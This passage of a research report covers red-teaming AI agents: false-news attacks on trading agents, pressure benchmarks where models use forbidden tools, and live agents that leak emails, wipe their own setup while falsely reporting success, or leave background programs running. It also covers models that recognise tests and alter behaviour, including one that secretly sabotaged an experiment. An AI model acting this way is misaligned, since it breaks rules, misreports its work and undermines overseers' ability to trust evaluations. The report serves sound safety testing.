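The agents did the most harm in the fast crash of 2020. In the slower crises of 2008 and 2022, they sold early and bought back before the lowest point, so the final low was no deeper. The safeguards helped in 2020, but the uncertainty range for that estimate includes no extra fall.

The 8.6 points are not a forecast, because other investors in the replay behave exactly as they did in 2020. They don't respond to the agents' effect on prices, either by buying cheaper stocks or by panicking at the deeper fall. The recorded prices also already include sales by funds that limit volatility, a group Kohli puts at up to $2 trillion. If AI agents replace some of those funds, the replay counts part of the selling twice. The comparison between fast and slow crises is more useful because it gives developers a reason to replay both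 kinds.

### Project Logos

Central banks are building a simulation that puts language models in the role of Kohli's rule-following agents. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, launched Project Logos on 4 June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language models will act as portfolio managers in a simulated market alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The project will compare how the two kinds of manager interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time.

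The researchers want to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. A BIS poster adds the aims of studying whether agents amplify stress and testing interventions that might change their behaviour. The Bank of England has also said that its testing will focus on herding in stressed markets (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The BIS plans to produce a working prototype and a report from Logos. The project page lists it as ongoing and gives no results. The comparison with fixed rules should be especially useful, because it could show whether language models add to the joint selling that Kohli attributes to automatic risk checks. To show this, the project would have to test the models with and without such checks.

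### What a single developer can learn

A developer does not know which other agents will be in the market during a crash, or what instructions they will have, but it can look for the conditions that make its own agent dangerous. In the fund game at θ = 0.6, the best choice changes when 20 others redeem. A developer can similarly add simulated sellers until its agent starts selling too. If this happens with only a few sellers, the agent needs changing, whichever agents are in the real market.

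The simplest group to simulate is many copies of the agent being tested, because the developer knows its exact prompt, its risk rules and roughly how many customers use it. The herding in Barton and colleagues' live records shows why this test matters. The test should include a run in which all the copies receive the same false headline.

A developer can also compare its agent with other public models. The panel used by Ross and colleagues needed only 2,240 answers: seven models, 64 scenarios and five tries each. A close match would be a warning, but a weak match would offer only limited reassurance, because the developer doesn't know its rivals' prompts, and Hansen and Lee raised the rate of herding from zero to 47% by changing the instructions alone.

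A simulation made up only of copies of one agent leaves out agents that try to profit from the others' habits. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) reports research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein, which found that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. An agent with a volatility limit often sells after a fall, so a developer should add an opponent to the simulation that tries to trigger that sale.

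These simulations also leave the agents' tools working. A developer could combine the tests by cutting off the price feed for all copies at once, or by having thousands of customers ask for human help in the same hour.

A single developer will find this problem harder to fix than to detect. If prices fall with the square root of total sales, a developer responsible for a tenth of the selling would reduce the fall by only about 5% if it stopped selling entirely. Kohli's results for slower selling assume that every agent slows down. A developer that slows down alone may sell after everyone else has pushed the price down, much like an investor who stays in a fund while the others redeem. Varying the selling thresholds among a developer's own customers is probably easier to justify, since some will sell earlier and others later.

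Supervisors could measure the combined risk if they knew how much agents were buying and selling in total. In 240 simulated economies, Kohli combined this total with public prices and an estimate of how strongly sales move prices. The resulting index explained 56% of the variation in later extreme falls, while the agents' share of the market explained 23% and provider concentration explained almost none. Kohli proposes an encrypted calculation that would add up trades across companies without revealing any client's data. Each developer could contribute its own figures, but a supervisor or a shared market service would have to organize the calculation.

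## Red-teaming trading agents with false news

Shared false information made prices far less accurate in Ross and colleagues' simulated market. Someone who wants to profit from the agents' trades can spread false information on purpose. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) looked for this failure and for missing safeguards that would make it worse. Their study, FARSIGHT, reviews published designs for trading agents, tests how three language models react to false reports, and puts the measured reactions into a simulated market.

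### Published designs without brakes

Wang and Saxena started with 127 papers from 2023 to early 2026 and kept the 15 that describe a complete trading agent. They rated each design on four abilities: foreseeing a crash, reacting to it, containing losses and recovering afterwards. To get full credit for reacting, a paper had to describe a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. Full credit for containing losses required a stated limit enforced by ordinary software.

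No design earned full credit on any of the four. Five earned partial credit for foresight, three for reaction, six for containing losses and seven for recovery. Sometimes the safeguard was another AI role, such as a risk team that has to argue its case to the other roles. Such discussions take time. TradingAgents, a popular open-source system, needed more than 240 seconds per decision in its fastest configuration. A flash crash can do most of its damage in a few minutes.

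Seven of the designs have official code, and none of it enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a number that the model writes into its report, and no program acts on it. QuantAgent's code lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. None of the seven can send orders to a broker, so the missing limits do no harm in testing, but a developer who connected one to a real account would have to add them. Xia and colleagues noticed the same gap in their survey, where papers often mentioned limits and halts but rarely gave enough detail to reproduce them.

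Two human raters agreed on 126 of 135 ratings. But when Wang and Saxena gave ChatGPT's research tool the same criteria for five of the designs, its ratings differed from the human ones in 24 of 45 cases, or 53%. It differed on foresight and reaction for all five designs. Wang and Saxena blame the tool, which had trouble finding evidence in long papers and drew on technical blogs instead. That is plausible, but it is clearly hard to tell from a paper alone whether a design deserves partial credit or none. The main finding is easier to check because it depends on whether a paper describes a halt that works without the model.

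### How three models reacted

GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each received 108 market situations three times. The model always held 300 shares and had to answer with one order to buy, sell or hold. The situations differed in the stock, the latest price change and whether the position was already losing money. Half included an unsourced report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating the company.

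DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every situation with the headline, and Luna sold in 77% of them. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Without the headline, the models behaved quite differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of the cases where the price had fallen by 6% and the position was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just opened the position.

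Wang and Saxena also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The oldest is a fake press release from August 2000 about Emulex, a Californian technology company. The SEC's *Mark S. Jakob* describes its false claims, which included an SEC investigation and the resignation of the chief executive. Emulex lost $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes, according to the SEC (2000). News On 6 reported that Nasdaq then halted trading and that the shares recovered most of the loss the same day. Anyone who had held on would have lost little. In the test, the release named a different company, and all three models sold the whole position every time they saw it.

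Luna was more careful with two other hoaxes, a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account about explosions at the White House and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. It held in 318 of 324 decisions, and its stated reason was nearly always that the news needed confirmation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of theirs. A developer who had tested Luna with only these two hoaxes would have called it robust and missed its failure on the Emulex release.

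A model's memory of real events can invalidate this kind of test, as it does historical replay. When the 2013 tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96%. It had apparently recognized the original event but not learned to doubt similar reports, so red-teamers need hoaxes that are not in any model's training data.

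The tests had no true reports for comparison, so a model that ignored all news would have scored perfectly. The models also had no way to look for a second source before answering. Selling on bad news can be reasonable, and plenty of people sold Emulex on a false report. The more worrying result is that three models from different companies all sold everything at once.

A broader follow-up, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), analysed about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks. Fabricated news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for text that tried to give the agent new instructions. The count includes any change in the number of shares, so some changes may have been small. Larger models were only partly safer. GPT-4o resisted some types of false content completely, but false factual reports still changed 93% of its decisions.

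The arrangement of AI roles made a bigger difference. A hierarchical team lowered the success rate of fabricated news to 9%, while a debate among equals left it at 74%. FARSIGHT argued that a team of roles inherits the weakness if a single model makes the final trade, but given the 9% result, this seems too pessimistic for some teams. Yan and colleagues found that an agent with a fixed procedure kept its returns stable under fake news, although the stories still influenced its decisions. They credit the agent's structure rather than any skill at spotting falsehoods.

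### From single decisions to a crash

To find out how such decisions affect a market, Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading, second by second, in one stock whose true value stays at $100. Each agent manages 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, the time TradingAgents took to decide. The agents' turns are staggered. The simulation draws each decision randomly from the measured frequencies. If DeepSeek sold in 89% of its answers in a given situation, a DeepSeek-based agent sells 89% of the time in that situation.

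Other traders buy whenever the price is below $100, at a rate of 80 shares per second for each dollar of the gap. Under steady selling, the price stops falling once these purchases match the sales:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 per second, should lower the price by $2.50. In the simulation, the price falls by 2.6%. Selling 220,000 shares over five minutes should lower it by about $9.20, and the simulated price falls by 9.2%, roughly as far as the market fell in the Flash Crash of 2010.

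A group of 400 agents also holds 120,000 shares, but a false headline makes them sell within a single four-minute cycle. If 14 in 15 agents see the headline and all of those sell, the formula gives a fall of $5.80. The simulated price fell further, by 9.6% on average at its lowest point, because each agent sells its whole position at once and each sale moves the price more as volatility rises. Wang and Saxena count any fall of 5% or more as a flash crash. One false headline caused a flash crash in every run with 400 agents, whichever model they used, and in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents.

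Agents that sell when prices fall can deepen a crash without any false news. In a crash the size of the one in 2010, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. Gemini agents deepened it only to 10.8%, and Luna agents had no effect. When the DeepSeek agents made decisions faster, every 60 seconds, the price fell by 35.9%.

The copied decisions and the common schedule are the weakest parts of the simulation. Real agents do not all take exactly four minutes. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% of runs with 600. Giving the agents five different investor profiles cut the crash rate with 200 DeepSeek agents from 92% to 4%, but with 400 agents the market crashed every time. Replacing the table of frequencies with live decisions by Luna did not change the number of crashes. The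 herding therefore seems fairly robust, although the number of agents needed for a crash depends on the simulation's assumptions.

That number also depends on the stock, which here is thinly traded. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough to crash the stock every time. Wang and Saxena put that at about 1% of the accounts that Robinhood reported for agentic trading in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to trade the same stock on one model's decisions. The simulated buyers also always know the stock's true value. Real buyers would probably hesitate, which could make a crash deeper and slow the recovery.

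### Why the exchange pause never started

US exchanges already pause trading in a stock when its price moves too fast. According to the NYSE, the permitted price band follows the average price of the preceding five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Wang and Saxena simulated this rule with a 5% band, and the rule did not pause trading in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents.

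The timing of the orders explains most of this. Suppose the agents' sales push the price evenly from $100 to $93 in four minutes. The five-minute average then covers one minute at $100 and four minutes at an average of $96.50, so it is $97.20. The lower edge of the band is 5% below that, at $92.34, so a stock that has lost 7% is still trading within its band. If the price had dropped that far in one second, the average would still have been about $100 and the edge $95. When the fall is spread evenly over four minutes, it has to reach about 8% before the price touches the lower edge. By then most of the agents have sold, so the price soon moves away from the edge.

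The real rule may be a little stricter than the simulated one. According to CertFuel, a study site for securities exams, the exchange updates the reference price only after a change of at least 1%. If so, the band lags behind the falling average, and a four-minute fall could reach it at about 6.6%. Under that rule, some of the simulated crashes might have triggered a pause. A pause did start about twice per run in the simulated crash of 2010 size, and it limited the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents to 12.9%.

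### Halts and limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena then added the safeguards that the published designs lacked. An automatic halt blocks new orders for ten minutes after the price falls unusually sharply within one minute. Hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. A third safeguard lets agents act on news only if a second source confirms it. The table shows how far the price fell on average with 400 DeepSeek agents.

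| Safeguard | After a false headline | In a crash of 2010 size |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Limits on positions and losses | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Halt and limits together | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The failures are more informative than the halt's success, which is partly built in because a market whose agents cannot trade behaves much like a market without agents. With hard limits alone, 6% of the headline runs still ended in a crash, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. Checking sources did not help against falling prices or when the second source was also wrong. If the check missed half of 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in 88% of runs.

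The most useful failure came from the ordinary stop-loss, an automatic sale at a set loss. Some of the live positions in Barton and colleagues' study lacked one. When agents used a 3% stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because the first forced sales pushed other agents past their own thresholds and they sold too. The halt did not help because stop-loss orders bypassed it. A stop-loss looks prudent in any test of a single agent, but for a large group of similar agents, the loss limit should stop trading without selling the position.

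Stopping agents also has drawbacks. In an hour without any shock, the halt blocked DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times. Wang and Saxena also tested true bad news that cut the stock's value by 8%. Agents without safeguards sold so much that the price overshot, and their owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held. With the halt and limits, the price settled at the stock's new value. But the simulation lasts only an hour, and an owner whose agent stops trading at the start of a decline like the one in 2022 could be stuck with the shares for months.

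Some evidence from real trading suggests that software limits hold when models don't follow instructions. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which six leading models each traded $10,000 on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days. The models often did not follow the risk guidance in their prompts, but a programmed cap of 15% per market held. All six still lost between 16% and 31%, since a cap can prevent one kind of disaster but can't correct poor judgment. The paper's own agent enforces position caps, a loss limit and a trading halt outside the model, but it appeared too late for FARSIGHT's review. Its loss limit closes the position, and this design caused the simulated market to collapse when many agents used it.

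Commercial products may also be safer than the academic designs. US brokers must keep limits on credit and order size under their own direct control, as *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) explains, and some laws require a kill switch. A customer's agent may therefore be subject to limits that its own code lacks. But these limits would probably allow an order to sell 300 shares that the customer already owns, because the order is small and requires no credit. Brokers would need a halt triggered by the combined activity of many customers' agents.

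### Testing the limit

It is difficult to predict how an agent will react to false news, because reactions changed with the model, the hoax, a single name and the state of the position, and nobody can test every future hoax. A hard limit is easier to test because it depends on a few numbers, such as the price, the position and the loss so far. A developer can try values just below and just above each threshold and confirm that the limit works whatever the agent has read. When time is short, testing the limit may be more useful than testing the agent on another hundred fake headlines.

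The limit's drawbacks need testing too. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran 1,680 simulated trading sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, some with gates that could reject orders. When asked to keep offers to buy and sell in the market, Sonnet without a gate traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. The gates prevented this but also reduced Sonnet's two-way trading by about 15%. Most of the rejected orders broke a rule about how many prices an agent may quote at once. Only 9 of 89 broke the cap on total size, so a broker could keep the cap and reconsider the other rule. As in TradeArena's replays, a clean record behind a gate is weak evidence about the agent itself.

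FARSIGHT covers three of the four ways a crisis differs from ordinary use, but its safeguards always receive correct prices from the broker. If the price feed freezes during a crash, a halt triggered by a sharp fall will never start, and the loss limit will use an old price. A developer should test what happens when the feed is cut. An agent that stops receiving prices should stop sending orders unless there is a good reason to keep trading.

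## Red-teaming agents under pressure, and agents that recognise a test

Ordinary software can enforce a loss limit, but many of an agent's rules exist only as sentences in a prompt or a company manual. An operations agent may have instructions not to stop another team's servers, or not to release code without a second signature. It can follow such rules for years if they never interfere with its work. In a crisis, the person who signs is unreachable, the approved tool returns errors, and a senior manager wants the job finished within the hour. Red-teamers create these conditions on purpose and count how often the agent breaks its rules.

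### A safe tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (AI systems copying themselves or gathering resources without permission). Each scenario gives the agent a job and two tools that could finish it. One is safe, and the prompt forbids the other and explains the harm it would do. Both tools are simulated, so the agent can't cause real damage.

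Every correct call to the safe tool returns an error, with a note that the agent did nothing wrong. The agent can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool. After 12 turns, or sooner if it gives up, it receives a message that raises the pressure. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or has held out through all 12 messages. In the series about time, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, while the senders rise in rank towards executives and board members. The other series use threats of financial loss, cuts to the agent's computing resources, hints that it will be replaced, offers of more power, or weaker oversight. Running each of the 979 scenarios under all six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tests.

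| Model | Forbidden tool used, no pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, tool has a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked equally safe without pressure, but under pressure Gemini used the forbidden tool about six times as often. A developer choosing between them based only on tests without pressure could not have predicted this.

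The models knew they were not allowed to use the tool, and said so in more than 99% of cases when asked directly. The last column shows the results when the forbidden tool had a name that didn't suggest danger but the prompt still contained the warning. Real commands seldom have alarming names, so this column is probably the better guide to behaviour in real use.

Some of the increase may come from the agent having more chances to break the rule, rather than from pressure. The calm result covers one round of up to 12 turns, while a full run has 13 rounds. An agent with a constant 5% chance of breaking the rule in each round would break it in 5% of calm tests and 49% of full runs. Pressure does seem to matter as well, since more than 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message. To separate such causes, *Instrumental Choices* (2026) changes one factor at a time,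 such as whether the official route is blocked or whether the shortcut would help.

### Newer models and absent colleagues

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) included a control for the extra turns. Its agents work in seven simulated organisations with staff directories, manuals and chat. A user hands over a task and leaves. The agent can finish only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that still lacks one of two signatures. The approvers are away and the agent cannot write to them, so it should do what it can and report what it could not finish.

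The pressure is mild, consisting of an instruction to see the task through and up to six automatic reminders if the agent stops early. Across 12 open models, it raised violations of rules in a manual from 32.2% to 43.6%. In the control, the agent received only a neutral notice when it stopped, and violations did not change significantly in 23 of 24 comparisons, so the instruction to continue seems to have caused most of the increase. Under pressure, violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

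The location of the rule mattered more than the pressure. When the user stated the manual's rule in the task instruction, pressured agents broke it in only 8.5% of runs. In 98.3% of the violations of the manual's rules, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool, so the agents had not overlooked the manual. Companies usually keep emergency procedures in manuals, so a developer should copy the few rules that matter most in a crisis into the agent's instructions.

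Many of the simulated tools also had an emergency option, which the manual allowed only under certain conditions, such as an open incident. None of the tasks with a rule met those conditions, but in the runs that Lee and colleagues examined closely, the most common kind of violation was using an emergency option after the normal route was blocked. They also included tasks in which the same action was allowed. Without these, an agent that never acts would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless in an outage.

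*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 cases in areas such as trading, lending and pay. The share of actions that broke a rule ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5.4 at 10.7%. The results for limits on the size of a trading position are the most useful for red-teamers. When a user explicitly asked for a trade above the limit, all eight models always refused. When the models had a return target and nobody asked them to break the limit, two broke it in more than 90% of cases and two others in more than 30%. A red-teamer who only asked agents to exceed the limit would therefore have passed all eight. Some agents also followed the rules at first but began to break them as their targets rose over 30 simulated periods.

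Agents can collectively break a rule even when each agent's actions are permitted. In a test in *EAIR* (2026), agents that pay compensation to customers shared a spending cap of $40 a quarter and could approve payments of up to $20 themselves. They exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those runs each payment was permitted. Stronger pressure to meet service targets raised average spending from $62.83 to $71.96, but the agents met the targets no more often. A program that adds up the payments and blocks any that would take the total over the cap would solve this problem.

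### Live agents with real tools

Scripted tests mostly find the kinds of failure their designers expected. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues instead let twenty AI researchers spend two weeks trying to break live agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging and other tools, and used either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Each had its own virtual machine, a lasting memory, an email account and an unrestricted command line.

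One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret, and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it offered what it called a "nuclear" solution and, after she approved, wiped its own email set-up. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found that the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. An operations agent trying to stop a data leak could similarly cut off its own access, report success and leave the data exposed.

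Other failures wasted resources. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file, it started two background programs that would run forever and announced that the setup was complete. Asked about doing the same for ten files, it correctly predicted that the programs would waste resources and be hard to stop, but it left the first two running. In another trial, two agents told to answer each other's messages kept replying for about an hour. Such waste is a nuisance on a quiet server, but it could slow repairs during an outage, when spare capacity is scarce.

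Claims of urgency also worked, and in a real emergency an attacker wouldn't need to invent the urgency. A researcher who told Ash that time was running out got a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine.

The human supervisors made mistakes too. One owner panicked at an apparently endless conversation and shut an agent down, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. The agents also often asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. That is cautious for one agent, but if hundreds did it during an outage, their owners could face a backlog like Waymo's.

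Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates. They also gave the agents broad permissions and let strangers contact them, against OpenClaw's security advice, so a more careful set-up might prevent several of these failures. Testers can easily check any system for false reports of success by comparing the agent's account with the state of the machine. Lee and colleagues similarly scored violations from logs and server records instead of the agents' reports.

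### Why staged emergencies look staged

Good conduct in an exercise is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in a real crisis if the agent can tell that it is being tested. A trading model's memory of past crashes creates a similar problem, but an agent can recognise a test without having seen the event before.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. For each of 746 records of tests and real sessions, every model was asked up to five questions, such as whether the exchange had arisen from a genuine need. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. If the models answered honestly,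 these scores are probably upper limits on how well they notice tests unprompted.

Models also mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates and did not always put this into words. Later that month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested.

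Some test results are already unusable because models recognised the test. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. The model had often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its conduct to represent "behavior in the real extreme situations" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator also declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

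The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to make its tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The models could not reliably tell the simulation's records from those of real use. But when asked, they could still identify the tests of their conduct because, according to the institute, the task itself revealed that it was a test.

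Agents can probably recognise staged emergencies as tests too. In PropensityBench, the safe tool fails every time, a forbidden tool that would achieve the same result is available, and increasingly senior people write to the agent about a single task. In real emergencies, most of the alarms are irrelevant, people contradict each other, and often no single action would fix everything. Better computer graphics or more convincing file names would not hide how simple the staged dilemma is.

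An agent may also mistake a real emergency for a test, especially if it has met hundreds of staged emergencies and no real ones. This would do no harm if the agent behaves better in tests, but it could be disastrous if the agent takes more risks because it thinks nothing is at stake.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

Agents often behave better when they suspect a test, but the evidence is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. At those rates, the overall measured rate would be 36% if the model suspected a test in a fifth of runs, and 24% if it always did. The comparison doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests.

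A model that suspects a test can also behave worse. In one SayDo run, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated test, then guessed that the testers wanted it to pour something, and poured. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment it objected to. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't, but there were too few runs to show a difference.

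*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites another study, which found that such remarks had little effect on behaviour. Both could be right, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and a model that does mention the test may not act on it. Evaluators therefore need to change whether the model believes it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

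Developers can check whether an agent behaves well only because it recognises a test by adjusting the model's internal activity. They record the activity on inputs that look like tests and on others that look real, and take the average difference as a sign of test recognition. They then subtract this difference while the model works through a simulated emergency. If it starts to break rules, its good conduct depended on recognising the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic used this method to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to mention tests, and that in some cases the model became more likely to misbehave.

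The method has had some success where researchers knew the right answer. In an experiment described in *A Calibrated Instrument*, researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The adjustment may affect more than the model's belief about being tested, so evaluators should compare it with random adjustments of the same size. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have.

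Any developer can build exercises from real records. A tester can take the logs of an ordinary working day and change one thing, such as when the monitoring system fails. Messages from a past incident can supply the confusion that invented scenarios lack. The logs work best when they come from the same family of models as the agent. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that all the models they compared judged real sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 more lifelike than those written by other models. Rewriting up to nine of the last messages did not remove the difference between families.

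### What a fruitless search proves

Shapira and colleagues could report cases instead of rates because one reproducible failure proves a weakness, at least under the test conditions. The value of a search that finds nothing depends on the chance d that it would have found a serious fault if one existed.

Suppose a developer starts out thinking that an agent is as likely as not to have such a fault. By Bayes' rule, after a search that finds nothing:

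chance that the fault exists = (1 − d) ÷ (2 − d)

If an agent has a 50% chance of having a fault and a search that would catch nine faults in ten finds nothing, the chance falls to 9%. If the search would catch only one in ten, the chance is still 47%. A search is less likely to find a fault when the agent can recognise a test. If there is an even chance that the agent recognises the whole exercise and behaves well throughout, the better search would catch only 45% of faults, and the chance of a fault after it finds nothing is 35%.

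An evaluator can learn little about d from the number of runs. Twenty runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 14% in one scenario, but are almost no evidence about another. Lynch and colleagues warn that a model's low rate may mean only that they didn't find the version of the scenario most likely to make it fail. They had developed the experiment scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Variants can also make a search look broader than it is. The tests that Anthropic stopped trusting for Haiku 4.5 were many versions of three basic scenarios.

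A list of the conditions a benchmark covers is more informative than its number of tests. PropensityBench has thousands of tests, but each applies only one of six kinds of pressure. These can occur alone or together in 63 ways, of which the benchmark covers six. A real outage could easily combine a deadline, a shortage of computing power and weaker oversight. It could also hit thousands of agents at once, which PropensityBench does not test.

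Developers can estimate d by planting faults, much as Wang planted leaks in market data to check a replay. One team trains several copies of the agent to break a rule under particular conditions, such as when two managers give conflicting orders and the approved tool is down. A second team then searches these copies without knowing what the faults are. If it finds seven of ten planted faults, d is roughly 0.7 for faults of that kind. The estimate may be too high for natural faults, because the first team can only plant what it has thought of. But if the second team finds only one in ten, the developer knows not to put much trust in a clean result from that team.

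## Faults injected on purpose to test agents that run computer systems

Testers can evaluate an agent by planting faults in the computer system it looks after. Because they know exactly what is broken, they can check whether the agent repaired it. This differs from planting faults in copies of the agent, which shows how good the testers are.

Computer operations suit this method better than trading or driving. A tester can copy an online shop, with servers and simulated customers, and break the copy as often as necessary. The copy also reacts to the agent's actions, going down if the agent stops the wrong server, whereas prices in a historical replay stay the same whatever the agent orders.

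### How chaos engineering works

Netflix helped make fault injection a routine practice under the name chaos engineering. *Chaos Engineering* (2017) starts from a measure of normal operation that reflects what users experience, which at Netflix was the number of videos customers started per second. Engineers predict how that number will respond to a fault, inject the fault, and compare the result with their prediction.

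*A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) gives an example in which Netflix engineers predicted that losing one server would not affect the number of videos served. A program called Chaos Monkey shut a server down, and the engineers compared the number of videos served with the number from a control phase. They would have more reason to trust the system if the number stayed in its normal range, while a drop would show developers a problem to fix.

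Engineers also try to limit the "blast radius", the harm an experiment does to users. *Observability and Chaos Engineering on System Calls for Containerized Applications in Docker* (2019) lists this among five principles, along with experimenting on the live system instead of a test copy. The damage an untested repair agent might do to a live system is hard to limit because nobody knows what the agent will do, so the main tests of repair agents use copies.

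To test an agent, the tester should compare the healthy system with the broken one and also run the broken system without the agent, because a bad repair can do more harm than the fault.

### Five tests of repair agents

In *AIOpsLab*, Chen, Shetty and colleagues (2025) inject faults into live applications, including a social network and a hotel booking site, with simulated users. They decided against recording and replaying past cloud outages because cloud systems vary and keep changing, and companies keep their incident data private. Some injected faults are only symptoms, such as lost network traffic, while others have a cause the agent can fix, such as a wrong setting. AIOpsLab scores agents separately on detecting a problem, locating it, explaining it and repairing it.

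*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) includes 42 outage scenarios based on incidents in IBM's own products. The faults include a cache that grows until memory runs out and a service running the wrong software version. GPT-4o fixed the outage in 21% of the easy scenarios, 12% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

Three tests from 2026 are more demanding. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 90 problems, including failing disks, and can add unrelated glitches as "noise". *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injects about sixty overlapping faults into one system over an hour. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks on realistic business software and checks whether a repair lasts.

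| Test and agent | Detecting | Locating or explaining | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab, OpsAgent with GPT-4 | 100% | 60% located, 83% explained | 67% |
| ITBench, GPT-4o | Not scored | 14% | 11% |
| SREGym without noise, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Not scored | 73% | 76% |
| SRE-Marathon, Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 | 78% (matching alerts to faults) | 49% | 1.7% |
| Incident-Arena, GPT-6 Astra | Not scored | Not scored | 59% |

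The AIOpsLab figures come from Microsoft's *Leaderboard*. The tests differ in difficulty and in what they accept as a repair, so the rows are not a record of progress. ITBench accepts a repair if the alert clears. Clark and colleagues point out that a program could pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems just by repeatedly restarting services. Incident-Arena keeps customer traffic running for three minutes after the agent stops. It also restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again, and fails any agent that damaged data or changed settings without permission.

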